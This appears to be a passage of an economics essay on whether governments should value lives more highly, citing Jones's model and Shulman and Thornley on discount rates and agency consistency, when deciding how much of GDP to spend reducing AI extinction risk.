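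In that case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, in which the best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

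| Value of a life | Best yearly spending on AI risk |
| --- | --- |
| $5 million | 8.3% of GDP |
| $10 million | 15.8% |
| $15 million | 20.2% |

Jones says his $15 million case includes some of AI's benefits, such as longer lives. It is only 50% above his ordinary value, a much smaller increase than the mixed baseline's factor of 4.4. Because he assumes that AI arrives however much anyone spends, a longer lifespan could apply to his question, and he calls his ordinary value conservative because it leaves out AI's benefits.

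In his equation, the best level of spending rises less than in proportion to the value of life. It is about 31 percent of GDP a year when a life is worth 4.4 times as much, and about 51 percent when a life is worth 35 times as much. This is because each further cut in risk costs more than the last and people have less left to live on. The longer baseline makes more difference when the risk is small. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the best spending is zero on ordinary values, but about 7 percent of GDP when the value of life is multiplied by 4.4.

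### Whether to scale up the value of a life

Multiplying the department's $14.2 million by 4.4 gives about $62 million, and multiplying it by 35 gives almost $500 million. People wouldn't pay either amount. The value of a statistical life is estimated from how people with ordinary incomes trade money against small risks, and a person can't spend 35 times as much on safety just because they might live 35 times as long. At $500 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $5 million to each American, more than most will earn in a lifetime.

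Discounting would shrink the increase even for someone who could pay. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies have discounted future benefits at rates of 2 to 7 percent a year. If the value of a life is proportional to its discounted years, giving someone with exactly 40 years left a 10 percent chance of 1,400 instead adds about 8 percent to that value at the lowest rate and less than 1 percent at the highest. The $14.2 million would become about $15.4 million or $14.3 million. The department's range for 2021, about $7 million to $16.5 million, was much wider than either increase. An agency would get a figure like $62 million only if it abandoned its usual discount rates and counted distant years in full.

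Any increase in the value placed on preventing a death would also have to apply at every agency. A driver killed on the highway next year loses the same chance of a long life as someone killed by AI. If the government valued preventing a death at $62 million for AI safety and $14.2 million for road safety, it could spend $50 million to prevent one death from AI while refusing to spend $20 million to prevent one on the road. Using the higher value everywhere would justify far more spending on roads, hospitals and clean air. AI safety would therefore gain less from the increase than Jones's model implies, because that model compares AI safety only with ordinary consumption.

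The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same could apply to deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. This reasoning concerns how people die, so it could justify a higher value for preventing slow deaths from an AI-designed pathogen, but not a higher value based on the centuries the victims might have lived.

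Governments also have a democratic reason to keep the ordinary baseline for public spending. Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on cost-benefit analysis because it is based largely on what citizens are willing to pay, and so rarely requires much more of them than is in their own interest. A government that valued lives at 35 times what citizens' choices imply would lose that justification, because it would be taxing people for lifespans that many of them don't expect and some don't want. US courts can also strike down rules they find arbitrary, and a value based on a disputed forecast of superintelligent medicine would be easy to challenge.

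Governments don't always count the money value of health, even for ordinary lifespans. Feldscher (January 2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Advocates of AI safety may find it hard to get governments to count even ordinary lifespans.

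If workers come to believe they have a good chance of living for centuries, they will presumably want more pay for dangerous jobs, and the measured value of a life will rise without any adjustment. An analyst who then multiplied that value by 4.4 would count the longer lives twice. Until then, surveys could ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk of death if surviving gave them a 10 percent chance of 1,400 healthy years. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would come from the people whose money the government is spending.
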